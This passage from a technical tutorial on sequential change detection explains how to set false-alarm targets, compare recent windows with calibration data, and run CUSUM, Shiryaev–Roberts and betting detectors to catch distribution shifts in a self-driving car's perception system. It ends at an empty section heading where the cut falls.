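| δ = 1%, after one hour | 30 frames (3.0 seconds) | 3,020 frames (5.0 minutes) |
| δ = 1%, after one day | 37 frames (3.7 seconds) | 3,650 frames (6.1 minutes) |
| δ = 1%, after one year | 48 frames (4.8 seconds) | 4,830 frames (8.1 minutes) |

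These figures include only the leading terms, and they overestimate the delay for small shifts. For a CUSUM detector tuned to the exact shift, David Siegmund's standard approximation gives about 24 frames instead of 28 for the large shift, and about 1,500 instead of 2,760 for the small one. The formulas are more reliable for estimating how the delay changes with the target. Multiplying A by ten adds 2.3/D frames, which is about half a second for the large shift and 46 seconds for the small one.

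Lifetime control adds relatively little delay here, since a year of healthy running adds only two seconds for the large shift. But a detector comes near this bound only if it is designed for late changes. Liu and colleagues simulated such a detector with δ near 5%. Its median delay rose by 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the change time grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). The bound for a shift of one standard deviation rises by 2. For that shift, an earlier method's median delay was 24 observations when the change came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000.

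### Choosing the target from costs

Wang and Xie describe the choice of a detector as minimising −A + λ × delay, where λ is the weight on delay. This cannot determine A, because the delay grows only with ln(A) and a larger A always wins in the end. Counting the cost of false alarms per frame solves the problem. Let c be the cost of a needless stop, h the harm per frame while a change goes undetected, and r the number of changes per frame. If changes are rare, the average cost per frame is about

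c/A + r × h × ln(A)/D.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best target, A = cD/(rh).

Suppose a needless stop is as bad as 20 frames of undetected change, and the bracket slips once per 1,000 hours, or 36 million frames. For a shift of one standard deviation, the best A is 0.5 × 20 × 36 million = 360 million frames, or 10,000 hours, which means one false alarm for every ten real changes. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations that does a tenth as much harm per frame, the best A is 1,000 hours. Engineers will rarely know these harms precisely, but they can err toward a higher A, because by the same formula, setting A ten times too low adds nearly five times as much harm as setting it ten times too high. The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the delay, so it does not suit a change that could cause a crash within seconds.

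A conventional target for the average run length can be far too low for the people who have to respond to the alarms. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory where the usual Shewhart limits would give an average run length of 370 samples if the samples were independent. At 30 samples per hour, that is a false alarm every 12.3 hours on average. The paper rejects the charts because they would stop production far more often than the factory's existing rules. The real data were correlated, which probably made false alarms more frequent.

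### Fleets and parallel monitors

False-alarm rates add up across vehicles. If 1,000 cars drive continuously, each with A = 1,000,000 frames, the fleet has a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, or 864 per day. With one real change per 1,000 hours of driving, operators would face about 36 false alarms for every real change. Engineers can set the target for each car by taking the fleet-wide false-alarm rate that operators can handle and multiplying the corresponding run length by the number of cars.

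The same rule applies to several monitors in one car, such as separate ones for day, night and rain. With K monitors, each needs a target K times as high. This rule is exact for e-detectors. Shin and colleagues show that the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, even if they depend strongly on one another, as long as each remains valid given all the data the monitors use. If any one of the K reaches K × A, their average has reached at least A, so the combined system has an average run length of at least A.

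The table shows what it takes to limit a whole fleet to one false alarm per day, using ln(A)/D for the delay.

| Monitors in the fleet | A for each monitor | Delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay, shift of 0.1 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 864,000 frames | 2.7 seconds | 4.6 minutes |
| 1,000 (one per car) | 864 million frames | 4.1 seconds | 6.9 minutes |
| 20,000 (twenty per car) | 17.3 billion frames | 4.7 seconds | 7.9 minutes |

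For a lifetime target, the chance that any car ever has a false alarm is at most the sum of the cars' individual δ values. With δ = 1% per car, about ten of the 1,000 cars could have one. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in the fleet to 5% requires δ = 0.005% per car. Compared with giving each car δ = 5%, this adds ln(1,000)/D frames to the delay, or 1.4 seconds for the large shift and 2.3 minutes for the small one.

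## Comparing a recent window with the calibration data

The limit ln(A)/D applies even when both P and Q are known. Engineers usually know neither and have only a sample from P. They often compare the latest observations with that sample and raise an alarm when the two differ too much.

1. Freeze a reference sample from before deployment, such as the calibration sample.
2. Keep the last w observations, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
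3. After each observation, or after every w observations, compute a two-sample statistic, which measures how much the window differs from the reference.
4. Raise an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold.

Wang and Xie note that a monitor comparing a recent window with a fixed reference uses constant memory and computation however long it runs. The reference needs to stay fixed because one that kept taking in new data would slowly adapt to gradual changes, such as dirt building up on a lens.

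### Two statistics

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares two samples of a single number, such as the nonconformity score. It is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions:

KS = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_win(z)|,

where F_ref(z) is the share of reference scores that are at most z, and F_win(z) is the same share for the window.

With enough data, this statistic can detect any change in the distribution of the score. But it is less sensitive in the tails, and coverage depends on the upper tail. Suppose the car's miss rate doubles from 10% to 20% while the smaller errors stay as they were. The gap at the 0.8-metre threshold is only 0.1. With a large reference and w = 100, a KS test at the 5% level rejects only if the largest observed gap exceeds 0.136, so it would often fail to detect this change. Counting misses works better here, because the probability of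 20 or more misses in 100 cases would be only 0.2% if the true rate were still 10%.

The kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also works for data with many dimensions, such as image embeddings. It uses a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two observations are. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/b), which is 1 for identical observations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant b sets the scale. Then

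MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. This is the average similarity within each group, added up, minus twice the similarity across groups. Engineers estimate it by averaging over pairs of observations.

With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if P and Q are identical, so enough data would reveal any change. A finite window can miss changes, especially if b is so large that all pairs look alike or so small that all pairs look different. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set b to the median distance between observations. They also warn that kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows.

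### Thresholds for repeated tests

Suppose an engineer applies the 5% KS test to 100 separate windows of 100 frames, which takes about 17 minutes at ten frames per second. If nothing changes and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% equally among the tests, so each test runs at a level of 0.05% and the threshold rises from 0.136 to about 0.204. The smallest shift in the mean that produces a gap as large as the threshold grows from 0.34 to 0.52 standard deviations. The correction keeps the chance of a false alarm within 5% only for those 17 minutes.

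A run-length target removes the time limit. With a target of A = 1,000,000 frames, each separate window of 100 frames can have a false alarm probability of 1/10,000, which gives a threshold of 0.223.

Testing after every frame detects changes sooner, but neighbouring windows then share all but one of their frames, so their statistics are strongly correlated. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, explain that a constant threshold makes false alarms unusually likely during the first w windows and unusually rare afterwards. They also criticise an earlier method because its run length often exceeds its target by orders of magnitude, which slows detection.

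Engineers can instead find the threshold by simulation. If they directly simulate one eight-hour shift, the resulting threshold carries no guarantee for the next shift. Cobb and colleagues avoid this limitation.

1. Draw 2w − 1 observations at random from the reference sample to act as a stream, and use the rest as the reference. Keeping the two apart matters because shared observations would make the window look too similar to the reference.
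2. Slide the window along this stream and record the w statistics.
3. Repeat many times.
4. Set the first threshold so that a share 1/A of the simulated streams exceeds it. Remove those streams, set the second threshold so that the same share of the remaining streams exceeds it, and continue in this way.

Cobb and colleagues argue that the thresholds differ only for the first w tests and then stay constant, so this short simulation is enough to set them for an indefinite run. The simulation still takes a lot of computation when false alarms must be rare. With A = 1,000,000, only one simulated stream in a million exceeds the first threshold, so estimating that threshold reliably takes many millions of streams.

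The simulation also assumes independent observations, because random draws destroy the time order. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) describes detectors with thresholds set on shuffled data. On two datasets in their original order, their false-alarm probability was between 68% and 99%, partly because of correlation and partly because of real drift. Setting the thresholds on data in its original order removed the false alarms but left almost no power to detect the change of interest.

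### Choosing the window length

A short window contains too little data to reveal a small shift. A long window can reveal one, but soon after a change it still holds mostly old observations, which dilute the new ones. If j of the w observations in the window come from Q, the expected gap between the window and the calibration data is j/w of the full gap between P and Q.

The table shows this trade-off for a KS test on normally distributed scores at ten frames per second, with independent frames and a very large reference. The test runs after every frame at a level of one in a million, so the chance of a false alarm within m frames is at most m/1,000,000. The delay is the time until the expected gap reaches the threshold, and actual delays would vary around it. The last row gives ln(A)/D for A = 1,000,000.

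| Window length | Threshold | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of 0.3 | Shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 frames | 0.269 | 7 seconds | not reliably detected | not reliably detected |
| 1,000 frames | 0.085 | 22 seconds | 71 seconds | not reliably detected |
| 10,000 frames | 0.027 | 70 seconds | 3.8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Theoretical limit | – | 2.8 seconds | 31 seconds | 4.6 minutes |

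No single window length w suits all three shifts. Engineers can choose w to detect the smallest shift that would do unacceptable harm, or run several windows in parallel and divide the false-alarm allowance among them.

The number of calibration cases also limits what a KS test can detect. With n calibration cases and a window of w cases, the effective sample size is nw/(n + w), which is always less than n. With 1,000 calibration cases, the threshold therefore stays above 0.043, even for a single test at the 5% level. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations produces a gap of 0.040, so no window is long enough to detect it reliably.

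### Variable windows and online kernel statistics

Some detectors adjust the window length to the data. ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, monitors the average of a bounded quantity, such as the miss rate. After new values arrive, it splits the window at different points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older data. Otherwise the window keeps growing. But ADWIN has no fixed reference, so it would not detect a problem in a car whose miss rate was already 25% on its first day.

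Kernel methods have to avoid comparing every pair of observations at each step. *Reproduction of scan B-statistic for kernel change-point detection algorithm* (2024) describes one way to do this. The scan B-statistic compares the window with several reference blocks of fixed size and averages the squared MMD values, and an alarm is raised when the standardised average exceeds a threshold. The usual formula for that threshold is accurate only for very high thresholds, and Cobb and colleagues report that it can be very inaccurate in practice.

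Jiang and Bodenham (2026), in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection*, describe several alternatives. Online kernel CUSUM computes such statistics for windows of different lengths and uses the largest. NEWMA keeps two running averages, one of which discounts old data faster, and compares them without storing past observations. Jiang and Bodenham's own method keeps a single weighted average of past data and discounts old data faster when new observations differ from that average. Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues (2022) present MMDEW in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection*. It groups the data into windows of exponentially increasing size, so its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

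### Evidence from images and data streams

In an influential early study, Rabanser and colleagues compared two-sample tests for machine learning. They altered two standard image datasets by adding noise, rotating images, removing part of a class or making adversarial changes. They varied the strength of each change and the share of images it affected. They tested at the 5% level with five random splits. The best method took the class probabilities from an ordinary classifier, ran a KS test on each and applied a Bonferroni correction. It detected 47% of shifts with 100 test images and 79% with 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but 14% of small ones.

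The tests also found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose split researchers generally treat as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference did not harm the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues tested each sample once and left continuous monitoring to future work.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors that monitor a classifier's errors on 16 data streams. ADWIN found the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM, which are designed to detect a lasting rise in the error rate, had fewer false alarms but responded more slowly. Gradual changes were generally harder to detect than sudden ones.

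All ten detectors ran at their default settings, so the ranking partly reflects how strict those defaults are. The choice of classifier also affected false alarm rates. On one stream, DDM raised a false alarm about every 238,000 observations with one classifier and about every 1,400 with another. *What Changed?* (2026) compares detectors more fairly by tuning each one until it raises no false alarms on unchanged streams. No setting in the range tested achieved this for DDM, and even after tuning, ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one family of artificial streams.

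Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, tested a window-based monitor on simulated driving video. They measured how far each frame was from the nearest of 141 stored training images, and combined the results for six frames by a method that allows for correlation between them. The monitor flagged all 74 drives in heavy rain and none of the 26 ordinary ones. But its guarantee limits the false-alarm probability to 1% per window. A drive of 120 frames, the average length in training, contains 20 separate windows, so the probability of a false alarm during the drive could reach 18% if the windows were independent. With only 26 ordinary drives, the experiment cannot rule out a true rate of about 10% per drive.

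### Recency prediction

The KS statistic and the MMD are fixed formulas, but a neural network can learn what distinguishes new data from old. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method for robots that repeat a task in separate episodes.

1. Set aside some past episodes at random. Divide the rest into older and more recent ones, and train a network to tell which of two episodes is more recent.
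2. Pair each new episode with one of those set aside, and have the network guess which is new.
3. Start with a wealth of 1. Multiply it by 1.46 after a correct guess and by 0.54 after a wrong one.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. Otherwise add the new episode to the recent ones, update the network and continue.

If old and new episodes are exchangeable, any network guesses correctly with probability ½. The two factors average 1, so the expected wealth stays constant, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This guarantee covers the monitor's whole lifetime, while the one in Yang and colleagues' monitor applies to each window separately. For the lifetime guarantee to hold strictly, each new episode should be compared with a set-aside episode that no earlier comparison has used.

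Luo and colleagues tested the method in a flight simulator, on an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They trained on images from the morning and afternoon, then fed in evening images in time order. Over 100 trials, the alarm came after 14.5 episodes on average. The wealth cannot reach 100 in fewer than 13 guesses, so the recency network was right almost every time. It had probably already learned to recognise fading daylight from the training data. In 300 trials without a shift, the method raised two false alarms. A conformal test martingale took 161 episodes to detect the change and missed it in 34 trials, while a version using features from a neural network took 37 and missed it once.

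The method also detected a change in camera angle in all 100 trials, after 22 episodes on average. An input monitor can therefore detect that a camera has been knocked out of position, at least on a runway, where every image has much the same layout. Images of city streets vary far more. In a hardware test, a robot docked at a target that the team gradually covered with white strips. The method raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot failed at episode 30. Neither martingale had raised an alarm by then.

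These results apply to gradual changes across separate episodes. Luo and colleagues used one image per episode because images from the same episode are correlated. If an episode is one drive, a single car needs at least 13 drives to raise an alarm, which is far too slow to catch a bracket that slips in traffic. A fleet that pools data from its drives could respond within minutes.

### When to use a window

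A window works well when engineers have a large reference sample, cannot predict the form of the change, and expect it to last long enough to fill much of the window. It also gives them a definite batch of data to inspect after an alarm. It works poorly for small, persistent changes because it discards evidence older than w observations. One remedy is the MMD-CUSUM test in *Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (2023), which adds up the amounts by which successive blocks exceed an allowance.

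Some faults in the settings show up only in operation. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested the population stability index, which measures the difference between two histograms. With the customary fixed threshold of 0.2, the index raised false alarms on 29 of 30 days at 100 cases per day, but on fewer than two days at 200 cases per day. Singh's figures for the Bonferroni correction are less trustworthy, because the text reports a large effect where the tables show none.

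| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Alarms on almost every batch, which stop when batches are larger | The threshold does not depend on w |
| False alarms cluster soon after each restart | A constant threshold for overlapping windows |
| Few false alarms on shuffled data, many on the same data in order | Correlation or real drift in the reference data |
| No false alarms over a period many times longer than A | The threshold is too high, and detection is needlessly slow |
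| The miss rate rises but the window test stays quiet | w or the reference is too small, or the statistic is weak in the tail |
| Alarms come long after sudden, obvious changes | w is too large |

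## Running CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors

CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts detector have no window, so they can accumulate evidence of small, persistent changes that window tests miss. Each summarizes the whole stream in one running number, which takes almost no memory or computation. But engineers have to specify both the old distribution P and the new distribution Q.

### From the likelihood ratio to CUSUM

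Let p and q be the densities of P and Q. The likelihood ratio of observation x_t is Λ_t = q(x_t)/p(x_t), which is above 1 if x_t is more typical of Q. To compare "the change came after observation j" with "nothing has changed", multiply the ratios of all observations after j. Earlier observations have the same density under both hypotheses, so they cancel. Nobody knows the change time, so CUSUM uses the value of j that gives the strongest evidence:

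W_t = max over j from 0 to t of (ln Λ_{j+1} + … + ln Λ_t),

where the sum for j = t is empty and equals zero. Wang and Xie show why this needs no stored data. A new observation adds the same amount to every sum, so the largest one stays the largest unless it falls below zero, where the empty sum replaces it. Therefore

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ln Λ_t), with W_0 = 0,

and the alarm comes when W reaches a threshold b.

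Each reset to zero restarts Wald's test and discards the evidence for "no change". A car's year of good performance therefore does not delay detection of a later fault, whereas it would in the tests of average risk since deployment. The time of the last restart before the alarm also estimates the change time ν.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts sum

CUSUM also has a product form, V_t = max(1, V_{t−1}) × Λ_t. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, point out that ln V and W are equal whenever they are positive. The two forms therefore raise the alarm at the same time for any threshold above 1.

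The Shiryaev–Roberts detector adds up the products for all possible change times instead of picking the largest. Its recursion is

R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × Λ_t, with R_0 = 0.

The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the change came just before observation t. Albert Shiryaev derived this statistic in the early 1960s from a Bayesian problem in which he assumed a small constant chance of a change before each observation and raised an alarm when the posterior probability of a change was high enough. As the assumed chance shrinks to zero, his statistic becomes R. S. W. Roberts independently proposed the same detector in 1966.

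The table shows both detectors calculated by hand. P is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0,1), and Q is N(1,1), so the log-likelihood ratio is x − 0.5.

| Observation x | Step x − 0.5 | CUSUM, W | Shiryaev–Roberts, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 16.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 71.0 |

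For a required average run length of A = 10,000, the simplest thresholds are ln 10,000 = 9.2 for W and 10,000 for R, so neither detector has raised an alarm yet. The last value of W comes from a change after the second observation, for which the product is e^3.3 = 27. This product contributes 27 to R, and the other five possible change times contribute the remaining 44. If the change is real, W rises by 0.5 per observation on average and should reach its threshold about 12 observations later.

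### Why a threshold of A is enough

Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, give the core of the argument for Shiryaev–Roberts.

1. If nothing has changed, Λ_t has mean 1, because averaging q/p over P gives the total area under q.
2. Given the past, the expected value of R_t is therefore R_{t−1} + 1. R gains one per observation on average, so R_t − t has mean zero.
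3. The same balance holds at the alarm time, so E_∞[R_τ] = E_∞[τ].
4. At the alarm, R is at least A. The average run length E_∞[τ] is therefore at least A.

The CUSUM statistic V is the largest of several positive numbers, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R is their sum, so V never exceeds R. With the same threshold, CUSUM therefore never raises an alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does, and the guarantee for Shiryaev–Roberts also holds for CUSUM. Both are e-detectors, so the limit on early false alarms applies to them too.

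Step 1 works for any density q, so if the engineers guess Q wrongly, the false-alarm guarantee still holds and only the detection delay gets worse. Step 1 does require the correct p.

The simple threshold can be far too cautious for CUSUM, and Wang and Xie's second proof of the run-length bound shows why. Each cycle between restarts has at most a 1/A chance of reaching the threshold and lasts at least one observation, so the average run length is at least A. This bound is loose because cycles last longer than one observation on average and their true chance of reaching the threshold is below 1/A. Both gaps widen as the shift gets smaller.

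### What is optimal, and by how much

In 1971 Lorden proved that CUSUM achieves the smallest possible Lorden delay to a first approximation as A grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM achieves this minimum exactly for every A above 1.

Shiryaev–Roberts does better by other measures. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (1985), Pollak derived a version that starts from a suitably chosen random value instead of zero. As A grows, the gap between its Pollak delay and the smallest possible one shrinks to zero. For the ordinary version, which starts from zero, the gap stays bounded. In *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007), Pollak and Tartakovsky proved an exact result for a change that comes after many false alarms, with the detector restarted after each. No detector with the same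 average run length then has a shorter average delay than Shiryaev–Roberts. This setting resembles that of the car whose remote operator checks and clears each alarm.

All these results assume independent observations and known P and Q. Pollak and Tartakovsky acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume Q is known, and treat this simple case as a benchmark for the best achievable performance.

Moustakides and colleagues calculated how long each detector takes to detect a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, with each threshold set to give an average run length of 10,000. For both detectors, the worst case is a change before the first observation, when the statistic is still at its starting value. The table gives their results, with shifts in standard deviations and delays in observations.

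| Shift | Threshold, CUSUM (V) | Threshold, Shiryaev–Roberts (R) | Worst delay, CUSUM | Worst delay, Shiryaev–Roberts | Delay after many restarts, CUSUM | Delay after many restarts, Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,574 | 5,604 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| 0.5 | 704 | 7,476 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 9,434 | 605 | 684 | 531 | 516 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 9,942 | 5,637 | 7,227 | 4,713 | 3,961 |

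The choice of detector hardly matters for a shift of one standard deviation. The two detectors differ far more in their exact thresholds than in their delays. Engineers who cannot calculate exact thresholds have to use A itself, which for a shift of 0.1 is close to the exact value for Shiryaev–Roberts but 200 times the exact value for CUSUM. By Siegmund's approximation, CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 would have an average run length of over two million and a worst delay of about 1,670 observations, compared with 605 at its exact threshold. Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of 10,000 would have a worst delay of about 700. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when A is the only threshold that engineers can justify.

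### When the assumed shift is wrong

Suppose the engineers design the detector for a shift of 1, but dirt on the lens moves the mean score by only 0.4. The average step is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so W drifts back towards zero and the alarm sounds only after an unusual run of high scores. In general, the average step is positive only if the actual new distribution is closer to Q than to P in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For normally distributed scores, this means the true shift must be more than half the assumed one.

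The table gives Siegmund's approximation for a CUSUM detector tuned to a shift of 1. The last column is for a detector tuned to the true shift.

| True shift | Average step | Delay, b = ln 10,000 | Delay, b = ln 1,000,000 | Delay if tuned to the true shift, b = ln 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 19 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 60 | 102 | 75 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 245 | 800 | 166 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 2,770 | 44,500 | 650 |
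| 0.1 | −0.4 | 12,600 | 501,000 | 2,590 |

A negative average step changes how the delay depends on the false-alarm target. For a shift of 0.4, making A a hundred times larger adds about 58 observations to the delay with the right tuning, but more than triples the delay with the wrong tuning. For a shift of 0.1 with the wrong tuning, the same increase multiplies the delay by 40, and the alarm takes 14 hours at ten frames per second instead of about four minutes. A shift in the opposite direction is even worse, so engineers who care about both directions need a detector for each.

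Tuning a detector to too small a shift delays detection much less than tuning it to too large a shift. With b = ln 1,000,000, a detector tuned to 0.4 detects a shift of 1 after about 44 observations, compared with 28 for one tuned to 1. It is therefore sensible to tune to the smallest shift that would do unacceptable harm. Quality engineers do this through the reference value, which they subtract from each standardised observation. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) set it to half the target shift and give 0.5 as a common default. This default, used in the detector traced above, is a poor choice for slow drift.

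### Searching for the shift

If harmful shifts range widely in size, engineers can run several CUSUM detectors with different tunings in parallel, at the cost of a higher threshold for each. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) detector goes further and searches over all shifts as well as all change times. For a normal mean, the best-fitting shift for the last m observations is simply their average, and the statistic becomes

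G_t = max over m of (sum of the last m observations)²/(2m).

For the six observations in the trace, G is 3.5. This value comes from the last four observations, whose average of 1.3 is the estimated shift. Lorden showed that, for a broad class of one-parameter distributions, GLR matches the ln(A)/D limit to a first approximation even when the shift is not known in advance.

GLR has two drawbacks. The first is the amount of computation it needs, because the best-fitting shift differs for every m and the simple recursion no longer works. After an hour at ten frames per second, each new frame requires a search over 36,000 possible change times. Wang and Xie cite a 2023 algorithm that reduces the computation per observation to the order of ln t, but only for certain one-dimensional distributions.

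The second drawback is that the threshold is harder to set. GLR fits the shift to the data, so its likelihood ratio no longer has mean 1 when nothing has changed. For a single normal observation the mean is infinite. The proof for Shiryaev–Roberts therefore fails, and A is no longer a guaranteed threshold. Siegmund and E. S. Venkatraman published an accurate approximation in 1995 for a shift in a normal mean with known variance. In other cases engineers usually have to set the threshold by simulating data from P, which takes a long time when A is large.

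Window-limited GLR considers only change times within the last w observations. Unlike the window tests of the previous section, it searches for the best starting point inside the window, so old observations need not dilute the new ones. Wang and Xie state that w must be at least ln(A)/D_min to keep the optimality, where D_min is the divergence for the smallest shift of interest. For A = 1,000,000 and a shift of 0.1, that is 2,760 frames. The computation per frame is proportional to w for simple families such as the normal, but at least of order w² in general. Shin and colleagues object that the theory behind the window length holds only in the limit of large A, and that the best length depends on the unknown shift.

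Adaptive CUSUM avoids much of this burden. It estimates the shift from earlier observations only, then uses the estimate to calculate the likelihood ratio of the next one. If nothing has changed, that ratio still has mean 1 given the past, so a threshold of A remains valid. Estimating a shift also takes fewer observations than proving that one occurred. Wang and Xie report that a window of order √ln(A) is enough, compared with ln(A) for GLR. The detector is slow to respond at first because the estimate just after a change still relies on data from before it.

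### When P is only an estimate

Errors in P are more serious than errors in Q because they undermine the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose engineers estimate the old mean from 1,000 calibration scores, which gives the estimate a standard error of 0.032 standard deviations. About one in six such estimates will be too low by at least that much. The detector then adds slightly too much at every step, and the excess accumulates.

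By Siegmund's approximation, an error of one standard error cuts the average run length of a CUSUM detector tuned to a shift of 1 from 1,000,000 frames to about 500,000. For a detector tuned to a shift of 0.1, the run length falls to about 28,000 frames, or one false alarm every 46 minutes instead of every 28 hours. If the error exceeds half the assumed shift, W climbs even though nothing has changed. An error in the other direction makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. With an error of one standard error, keeping the run length of the detector tuned to 0.1 above half its target would take about 40,000 calibration scores.

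The shape of P also matters. Under the normal model of the trace, a score of 6 adds 5.5 to W, so two such scores in a row push W past the threshold of 9.2. Such scores are almost impossible under the model, but real position errors may well include them. Shin and colleagues warn that even finding a valid threshold can be hard without a well-understood old distribution or a large sample from it.

One safeguard is to treat any old mean up to two standard errors above the estimate as "no change" and build the likelihood ratio against the top of that range. If the normal model is right, the guarantee then holds for every mean in the range. But the detector now has to distinguish a new mean of 0.1 from an old mean of 0.063, which increases the delay from 4.6 minutes to 34 minutes by the ln(A)/D formula with A = 1,000,000.

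## Building a betting detector when the new distribution is unknown

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts need densities for both the old and new distributions. But their false-alarm guarantee requires only that the likelihood ratio is never negative and has an expected value of 1 if nothing has changed. Engineers can therefore replace the ratio with any non-negative factor whose expected value is at most 1 under the same condition. Such factors exist even when the densities are unknown. For the car's loss monitor, an upper bound of 10% on the miss rate is enough to construct one.

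### Testing by betting

Statisticians describe this approach as gambling. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that something has changed. Each case multiplies the bettor's wealth by a factor L_t ≥ 0. The bettor fixes the terms of each bet before seeing the outcome, and the terms must satisfy

E[L_t | earlier cases] ≤ 1 if nothing has changed.

Nobody can expect to profit from such bets unless the distribution has changed, so large wealth is evidence of change. The detector raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ.

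1. Let the bettor quit when the wealth reaches 1/δ, or after n cases if it has not reached it by then.
2. No bet raises the expected wealth, so the expected final wealth is at most 1.
3. Let p be the chance that the wealth reaches 1/δ within n cases. Whenever it does, the final wealth is at least 1/δ, so the expected final wealth is at least p/δ.
4. Therefore p/δ ≤ 1, which means p ≤ δ. This holds for every n, so it also holds for a monitor that never stops.

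With δ = 1%, the detector raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100. The recency test for robots used this rule with factors of 1.46 and 0.54.

The proof uses only the fact that expected wealth is at most 1 when the bettor quits. An e-process is any non-negative process that starts at 1 and has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time. Not every e-process is the wealth of a single bettor. If many old distributions are possible, a statistician can play a separate game against each one and count only the smallest wealth. Shin and colleagues mention that this is necessary when testing whether data come from some log-concave distribution, a broad class that includes the normal. No single bettor can make useful bets that are fair under every member of the class, but an e-process can still detect violations. Ramdas points out that using only e-processes loses nothing, because every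 alarm rule with a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most δ is equivalent to an e-process with a threshold of 1/δ.

### A bet on the miss rate

Let x be a loss between 0 and 1 whose mean is promised to be at most m. For the car, x is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and m is 0.1. The bet is

L = 1 + λ(x − m),

where λ sets the size of the stake. If the promise holds and λ is not negative, the expected factor is at most 1. A loss of zero gives the smallest factor, 1 − λm, so the wealth stays non-negative as long as λ is between 0 and 1/m. For the car, the largest allowed λ is 10. At that stake a miss multiplies the wealth by 10, and a single hit wipes it out.

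Suppose the miss rate rises from the promised 10% to 30%. Money grows by multiplication, so the best λ is the one that maximises the average logarithm of the factor:

0.3 × ln(1 + 0.9λ) + 0.7 × ln(1 − 0.1λ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = 0.2/0.09 = 2.22. A miss then multiplies the wealth by 3 and a hit multiplies it by 0.78. At the promised miss rate, the expected factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the bet is fair. At a miss rate of 30%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.154 per labelled case on average. The simplest threshold for an average run length of A = 10,000 is a wealth of 10,000, which takes about ln(10,000)/0.154 = 60 labelled cases to reach.

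The factors 3 and 0.78 are also the likelihood ratios of a miss and a hit when a miss rate of 30% is compared with one of 10%. The growth rate of 0.154 is therefore the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, and 60 cases is the ln(A)/D limit. In this example, the best bet does as well as a CUSUM detector that knows both rates.

The wealth grows more slowly with other stakes. Halving λ to 1.11 raises the delay from 60 cases to about 73, and doubling it to 4.44 raises it to about 130. If λ is above about 5.3, the wealth shrinks in the long run even though the miss rate has tripled. Engineers who are unsure of the right stake should therefore choose a smaller one.

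The same bet works for graded losses, such as the fraction of a pedestrian's outline that lies outside the region. For the same average loss, wealth grows faster when the losses vary less. If every loss after the change is exactly 0.3, a stake near 10 almost triples the wealth with each case, and nine cases are enough to raise an alarm. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if losses can exceed 1, so engineers could bet directly on the position error in metres if they could promise an upper limit on its mean.

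### Starting a new bettor at every case

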